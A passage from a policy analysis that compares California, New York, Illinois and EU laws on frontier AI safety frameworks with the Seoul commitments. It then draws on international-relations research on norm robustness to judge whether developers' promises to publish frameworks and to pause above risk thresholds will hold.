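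A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of in-house use. But the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final vote. So a developer can set a very high threshold and still comply.

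Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Nobody has to approve the justification, so it might be enough for a developer to say that its competitors have weaker safeguards.

Whether a developer has complied therefore depends on the order of events. If it releases a model that has crossed a threshold ruling out release, it has broken its own framework and so the law. But if it raises the threshold on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 1 April, it has probably complied, although the public learned of the looser threshold four weeks after the release. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new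 version by the day it takes effect.

A company has less need to amend its safety framework if the wording is vague enough to leave room for interpretation, as an early dispute over SB 53 showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which had tracked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyber attacks, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

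Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This rule may be important for promises made outside the framework, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages such risks.

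### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same coverage thresholds and 30-day rule on changes as SB 53. The dates and penalties in the following table come mainly from the laws' texts, including the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
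| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, rewritten 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

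In New York, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The state is also setting up an office in its financial regulator that can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. This lets the state close some gaps without a new statute. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate would have the office write regulations on frontier models and review them every year.

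Illinois added an audit requirement, which the other two states had left out. Every year, a large developer will have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and has to describe any material deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

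The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move beyond transparency towards outside verification. Outside verification would make breaches harder to hide, and an auditor could notice that a developer had changed its framework without publishing a justification. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the framework is strict enough. If a developer cuts its promised testing from 400 hours to 100, explains why and completes those 100, it can pass the audit. The developer also chooses the auditor, so the ban on financial interests doesn't make the auditor fully independent.

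### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding in all 27 member states. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue for the developers it covers.

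The Act states these duties in only a few lines. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how companies can meet them, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

The code's chapter on safety is much more specific than the American laws. It requires a framework that covers four risks: loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A signatory has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet that standard. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. If it changes its framework, it has to record how and why, and send the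 new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including eight of the 20 Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The AI Office can organise a revision of the code without amending the Act, so the two resemble a stable core and a flexible annex. A revised code could be weaker, but the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would remain. Companies can rely on the code only until European technical standards replace it, so those standards may matter more in the long run. Anyone who wants to keep the code's stricter provisions will have to follow the drafting of the standards.

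Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's penalty for one violation. The fines are for breaking the Act, not the code, but the Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets the amount.

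### Which Seoul promises are now law

The table below compares the eight Seoul promises with these laws. "Code" marks commitments that only signatories of the EU code have accepted. The state duties on developers already apply in California and will apply in New York from January 2027 and in Illinois from January 2028.

| Seoul promise | The three states | EU | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and around training | Summarise assessments at release; no specific duty around training | Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU; partly California |
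| II. Set risk thresholds | Describe thresholds of the company's choosing | Code: define acceptable risk in advance | California, but at any level |
| III. Explain safeguards | Describe them | Code: describe and justify them | California |
| IV. Stop if risks exceed the thresholds | Only if the company's framework requires it | Code: go ahead only if risks are acceptable | Nowhere as a general rule |
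| V. Keep investing in these abilities | No duty | No specific duty | Nowhere |
| VI. Assign responsibilities and enough resources | Describe internal governance; no duty on resources | Code: both | Governance in California; resources nowhere |
| VII. Publish how the company carries out its promises | Publish the framework and a report on each release | Mostly reports to the regulator; code: some public summaries | California |
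| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | State their role; Illinois adds an audit | Code: use outside evaluators, with exceptions | California |

The companies' duties to describe and publish have become law much more often than their promise to stop. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's, which go directly to regulators. A developer subject to both therefore has to disclose some information to the public and more to the Commission. None of these laws sets a level of risk above which companies may not release a model. The Commission could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, but it would have to decide case by case.

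An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, would have banned a large developer from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The law as rewritten in 2026 doesn't contain this ban.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a developer that earned $400 million last year has no duty to publish or follow a framework in any of the three states, however capable its model is. Several smaller Seoul signatories, including the Chinese start-ups, probably fall below the threshold. But the EU rules apply to them if they sell a sufficiently powerful model in Europe.

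### How a law can lose force

The American laws were weakened mostly before they took effect. According to the California committee's analysis, legislators changed SB 53 to answer its opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department will now recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

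New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated changes to it. She signed the original version that December on the understanding that legislators would replace it, which they did 14 weeks later, according to the dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new version cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Anyone can compare the two versions, which is easier than finding out why a sentence was removed from a summit draft, but this did not prevent the cuts.

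The EU has also shown that a legislature can postpone duties it has already adopted. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The law moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

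The delay doesn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, so it did not weaken the legal version of the Seoul promises. But it helps show how much protection a statute gives. The original date would have applied if the European Parliament and the member states had failed to agree, yet supporters of the delay still got it through in about eight months. At a summit, they would only have had to leave the date out of the next statement.

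State laws in the United States face a further threat from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed this failed attempt in Congress to stop the states. On 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

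An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to overturn one. The order did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the administration, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Repealing one state's law would therefore change little for developers.

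A single act of Congress, however, could override all three. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". A federal law could be stricter than the state laws, but it could also remove the duties they impose and put little in their place.

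The states have prepared for a federal law that doesn't override theirs. California and New York let developers follow federal incident reporting rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Illinois accepts federal rules only if they also require equivalent audits. These provisions work like non-regression clauses in which the state law is the baseline and a state agency decides whether federal rules meet it, but they can't bind Congress.

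Even if its text never changes, a law can also lose force if nobody enforces it. In all three states only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework, and New York and Illinois explicitly rule out private lawsuits under these laws. An attorney general who disliked the law, or lacked staff with the technical knowledge to investigate a developer, could bring no cases.

### Do legal minimums lower voluntary standards?

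Some critics of minimum standards fear that companies will do only what the law requires. Before a law exists, a developer can gain a good reputation by promising more than its rivals, but afterwards customers and journalists may be satisfied with legal compliance and give less credit for extra promises.

A legal duty to follow their own frameworks gives developers a stronger incentive to make weaker or vaguer commitments. Suppose developer A promises 400 hours of testing and does 300, while developer B promises 200 and does 250. Only A has broken the law, even though it tested more. A's lawyers would have good reason to recommend promising less next time, or replacing "400 hours" with "appropriate testing". The company might keep testing as much as before, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a number.

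A developer can also keep its stricter promises in a document that it doesn't present as its legal framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A regulator might still argue that the voluntary policy meets the law's broad definition of a framework, but having two documents makes the distinction easier to defend.

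Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing fits the critics' argument, but the company gave other reasons and had begun weakening the promise before SB 53 existed. It also supported SB 53, according to the California committee. OpenAI's behaviour in August 2026 is evidence against the argument, since it paused training and tightened its safeguards although no state law specifically required either step. Separating the law's effect from that of competition would require comparing many frameworks from before and after the law, including those of companies it doesn't cover.

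Legislators could reduce the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum amount of testing. If the law required 300 hours, B would break it by testing for only 250, whatever its framework promised. A could still reduce its legal risk by cutting its promise from 400 hours to 300, so a minimum protects the promise only up to the level that legislators choose. They could protect more of A's promise by treating a missed voluntary target less severely than a breach of the minimum, for example by requiring a public explanation instead of a fine.

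## What research on international norms finds about their stability

No jurisdiction imposes a general legal duty to keep a model off the market once its risks exceed a threshold. A company's promise to do so therefore depends largely on whether developers and governments still believe a responsible company should keep it. Political scientists call this kind of shared expectation a norm, and they have studied norms on subjects such as whaling, torture and mercenaries to find out why some last longer than others.

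### How norms emerge and spread

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". They describe a life cycle with three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt the norm. Once enough states have done so, others imitate them, partly because leaders want to be seen as respectable. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that people stop debating it.

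Women's suffrage and the ban on landmines both spread quickly once about a third of all states had accepted them. By 1930, more than 80 years after the 1848 women's rights convention in Seneca Falls, New York, 20 countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. The campaign against landmines moved much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a good theory of why norms spread faster after about a third of states accept them.

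A norm's success depends on which states support it as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state's support, so France and Britain, which made landmines, mattered more than a country that had never used any. But a norm can spread without every critical state, as the landmine norm did even though the United States refused to sign the treaty. The American government explained why it still needed mines in Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that it recognised the norm, since otherwise it would have had no reason to explain itself.

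Later researchers complained that this account explains little about how norms decline. *How Norms Die* (2014), an article about torture and assassination in American security policy, observes that most earlier literature assumed norms would become stricter over time. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) point out that the life cycle includes plenty of conflict at the beginning but hardly any once a norm is established. Finnemore and Sikkink did recognise that many new norms fail to spread, but that is a different problem from the decline of an accepted norm.

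### Disputes over validity and application

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that contestation, or open dispute over a norm, is sometimes harmless, depending on what people are disputing. A developer that argues its new model is not above the risk threshold is disputing how the norm applies, while one that argues developers should be free to release models above the threshold is disputing the norm's validity. Disputes over validity tend to weaken a norm. Disputes over application are normal, because no drafter can foresee every case, and settling them can make the norm clearer.

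They tested the idea on two cases. One was the "responsibility to protect", which governments accepted at a UN summit in 2005. Under this norm, each state must protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and if it fails, other states should act through the UN Security Council. In 2008 a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military government refused foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, wanted to apply the norm, but other governments disagreed, and the argument made it clearer that the norm did not normally cover natural disasters. In 2009 a large majority in the General Assembly decided not to renegotiate the norm.

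The second case, the ban on commercial whaling, went less well. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, after environmental groups encouraged developing countries with no whaling industry to join and supply the necessary three-quarters majority. The United States threatened to restrict fish imports and fishing rights for countries that kept whaling. By the end of the decade, commercial whaling had stopped. But the dispute gradually moved from how to apply the rules to whether a ban was justified. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

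The two cases fit the theory, but they don't establish whether disputes over a norm's validity come before its decline. Governments may question a norm's validity because they can already see that it is losing support, which would make the dispute more a symptom of the decline than a cause. Disputes about how to apply a norm can also leave the people it is supposed to protect unprotected. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann placed the disagreement over Syria in this category, and by 2013 it had kept the Security Council from acting against the Syrian government's attacks on civilians.

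The two kinds of dispute can also be hard to tell apart. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, acknowledge that an argument about how a norm applies can conceal an attack on the norm itself, or slowly weaken the norm. Their example is conservative American administrations that challenge reproductive rights in the language of human rights. The American amendment to the Beijing declaration in 2005 was similar, since it would have reaffirmed the Platform while attaching a narrower interpretation. One way to expose such an attack is to ask the challenger what would count as a violation. A developer that only disputes how a threshold applies to its model should be able to name a test result that would stop the release.

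### Four signs of robustness

In 2019 Deitelhoff and Zimmermann proposed four signs of a norm's robustness, meaning how well it keeps its acceptance and its effect on behaviour when challenged. They judge acceptance by whether states or companies still express support for the norm and whether third parties object when someone breaks it. They judge the effect on behaviour by whether most of those the norm applies to comply and whether they have written it into laws, procedures or budgets.

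Researchers need several signs of whether governments accept a norm, because any one of them can be misleading. In the late 1980s compliance with the whaling ban was nearly perfect, but some governments complied because they feared American sanctions. A researcher who looked only at the number of whales killed would have overestimated how widely governments accepted the ban.

Deitelhoff, Zimmermann and three colleagues later applied the idea to six cases. *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness*, from the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF, introduces them. Four are contemporary: the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling ban and the duty to prosecute international crimes. The other two are the slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. Many people once considered both practices acceptable, so the decline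 of a norm can be an improvement.

The main finding of *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) is that norms usually weaken when challengers dispute the validity of their core claims. Norms tend to remain robust when the dispute is about how to apply them, provided it does not become permanent. The challengers' relative power mattered in the historical cases, while in the contemporary ones disputes shifted to validity when states thought the institution in charge was treating them unfairly.

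The duty to prosecute is an example. In 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. The African Union asked the UN Security Council to suspend the case. When the Council did not, the Union told its members not to help arrest him. Lesch and colleagues compare this dispute with the American one over torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Opposition to the court became more radical and spread across Africa, but the American challenge did not spread to other countries. They attribute much of the difference to hierarchy. African governments could not get a hearing from the Security Council, where a few powerful states have a veto, while the UN Committee against Torture gave the United States and its critics a place to argue.

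This explanation is plausible, but the cases differ in other ways too. Many African governments objected to the court together, while the United States was largely alone. American officials also mostly claimed that their interrogation methods were not torture, rather than that torture was acceptable. Formally, that is a dispute about how the norm applies, which should do less damage according to the researchers' own theory.

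### Do norms die?

The political scientist Ryder McKeown was more pessimistic about the norm against torture. In a 2009 article, he traced the rhetoric, policies and practices behind American interrogations after the 2001 attacks. He concluded that the norm faced a crisis of legitimacy within the United States, and that more torture by liberal states could cause an international one. In his view, the Bush administration both broke the norm and campaigned against it, using methods much like those of the campaigners against landmines. The administration recast a humanitarian issue as a security one, reversing what the landmine campaigners had done.

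Charli Carpenter, who studies humanitarian campaigns, objected in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) that McKeown relied too heavily on the American public's apathy and had no good measure of how other countries reacted. She also thought breaking the norm might damage the American government's moral authority and leave the norm largely intact. Later events partly support her. President Obama banned the harshest methods in January 2009, and Congress put limits on interrogation into law in 2015, although prosecutors never charged the senior officials responsible.

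Carpenter did find one of McKeown's ideas worth pursuing. A government that breaks a norm but denies it still treats the norm as valid, while one that openly claims a right to break it does not. If open claims do more damage, activists who press a government to clarify its position may make things worse. The same could be true of people who press AI developers to state whether they would ever release a model above a threshold. But concealment is probably more dangerous with AI than with torture, because former prisoners can testify about how interrogators treated them, while few people outside a company can examine a model before its release.

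Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn explain more generally how norms disappear. In their 2012 article, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarise it, the process starts when some states break a norm and go unpunished. The norm is gone once people no longer describe the new practice as a violation, although the case studies do not examine that last step. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), Panke and Petersohn used six further illustrative cases to ask why some challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. They found that when a norm is not part of a system of international negotiations, challengers dispute it by breaking it.

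The strongest disagreement comes from Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*. They re-examined four norms that other researchers had declared dead or dying: those against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states must declare war before fighting. They found that the norms had become obsolete, changed or been replaced, but had not simply vanished. They argue that earlier studies relied too much on compliance, which rises and falls, and treated each norm in isolation, when norms are embedded in wider sets of rules that help them recover, sometimes after a long time.

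The same facts about submarine warfare can support both sides. Under a 1936 protocol, a submarine generally had to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Germany, Britain and the United States all broke this rule in the Second World War. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the US Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific. Someone who measures compliance and punishment would conclude that the norm had died, but by Panke and Petersohn's own test it had not quite disappeared, because the judges still called the sinkings a violation.

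The disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. Percy and Sandholtz take "die" to mean "cease to exist in any form", a condition few norms will ever meet. *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, a review of the field, describes several measures of a norm's strength, including compliance, implementation and concordance (how widely states accept the norm), and notes that researchers often combine them. For an AI commitment, survival in some form is too low a standard. A promise to test models could survive as a general belief that testing is good even if developers stopped running the tests that would find a dangerous ability.

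### Two AI norms

The four signs give different results for two of the promises companies made in Seoul: to publish a safety framework and not to deploy a model above a risk threshold.

| Sign | Publishing a safety framework | Not deploying above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated acceptance | Twenty companies promised it; legislators in two US states call it industry best practice | The same 20 promised it; several leading developers have since made safeguards or pauses depend on rivals |
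| Third-party reactions | Non-profits track who has published; no government has the job of checking | Commentators disagreed about Anthropic's changes; none of them could impose a penalty |
| Compliance | 12 of 20 by early 2026 | Largely unknown |
| Implementation | Law in California, and soon in New York and Illinois | Nine of 12 frameworks have conditions for halting deployment; no general law |

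Evidence on the strength of the publishing norm is mixed. Legislators have written it into law, but eight signatories had not complied. The likely explanation is that the California law covers large developers, most of which had already published something, while many of those that had not are smaller or based outside the United States. The norm is therefore fairly robust among large American companies and weak elsewhere. Because of the law, outsiders won't know whether a company that publishes a framework in 2027 accepts the norm or only wants to avoid a fine.

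The promise about thresholds was just as widely accepted in 2024, but acceptance has since narrowed. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each made some of their safeguards depend more on what rivals do. In Lesch and colleagues' terms, a dispute spread among the companies. The companies may have influenced one another, or each may have responded separately to the same competition.

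The companies' arguments do not fit neatly into either category of dispute. In its disagreement with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI disputed only application, arguing that its framework did not require the safeguards for that model. Anthropic went further in its 2026 rewrite, rejecting the unconditional duty in the Seoul text on the grounds that a careful developer should not have to stop alone while others continue. It does not defend releasing dangerous models in general. Percy and Sandholtz might call this a modification, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory gives more reason for concern, because Anthropic is questioning whether the duty should bind a developer acting alone at all.

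Anthropic also published a long explanation of its reasons. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, this is evidence that the company still recognised an expectation to pause, much as the American government recognised the norm against landmines when it defended their use in Korea. It would be a worse sign for the norm if a developer released a model above its threshold without explanation.

Compliance is the hardest sign to judge for the threshold norm. Because companies set and apply their own thresholds, a record without violations may only mean that nobody found one. The promise has also rarely faced a public test. Even if OpenAI's handling of Astra and Anthropic's of Claude Opus 4.6 both counted as kept promises, they would be weak evidence, because developers who kept the promise only half the time would still have a 25% chance of keeping it twice in a row. Their chance of keeping it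 ten times in a row would be about 0.1%, so passing ten public tests would be much stronger evidence.

### How well the findings transfer to AI

Most of this research concerns norms between states, often decades old and backed by treaties. The two AI norms are about three years old. At the same age, the campaign for women's suffrage had not yet won the vote in any country, so a few years of mixed evidence is too little to conclude that either norm is failing. However, a company can rewrite a framework in weeks, while a state usually needs much longer to leave a treaty and change its laws.

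Companies are also less permanent than states. Inflection AI signed the Seoul commitments two months after Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. A norm that depends on about 20 companies can lose support when one of them is sold, goes bankrupt or changes strategy, even if no one disputes what the norm requires.

The idea of a tipping point applies especially poorly to thresholds. Every country that gives up landmines makes some people safer, whatever the United States does. But if nine of ten leading developers withhold models that can help people make biological weapons, and the tenth releases one, much of the protection is lost. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, every developer with such a model is critical. The publishing norm is more like the landmine ban, because each new framework is useful even if other companies publish nothing.

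Percy and Sandholtz's point about wider sets of rules is more encouraging. State laws now support the norm of publishing a framework. The threshold norm has less direct support, but it resembles older expectations in other industries, such as not selling a medicine until someone has shown that it is reasonably safe. After a serious accident, legislators and judges could draw on those expectations even if every developer had dropped its own threshold, but that would be too late to prevent the harm from that accident.

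The findings on fairness probably apply to AI commitments too. If a few governments and companies set common thresholds without giving Chinese or Indian developers a say, those developers might dispute the group's right to set limits for everyone, as African governments disputed the court's right to pursue a sitting president. The whaling ban illustrates the opposite mistake, because many countries that voted for it had no whaling industry to give up. A majority of states without frontier AI developers could similarly adopt strict limits, and the countries with such developers might then reject the rule itself.

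A more basic limit of research on contestation is that it covers open disputes. Whaling countries had to argue against the ban at commission meetings, and governments disagreed openly about the cyber norms in UN negotiations. Nobody had to argue against the Seoul ministers' plan for AI thresholds, because the next host could leave it out. A researcher looking for speeches against the plan might find none and wrongly conclude that it was robust. The four signs would be a better test, but only if someone kept checking whether governments still mentioned the plan and had done any of the work.
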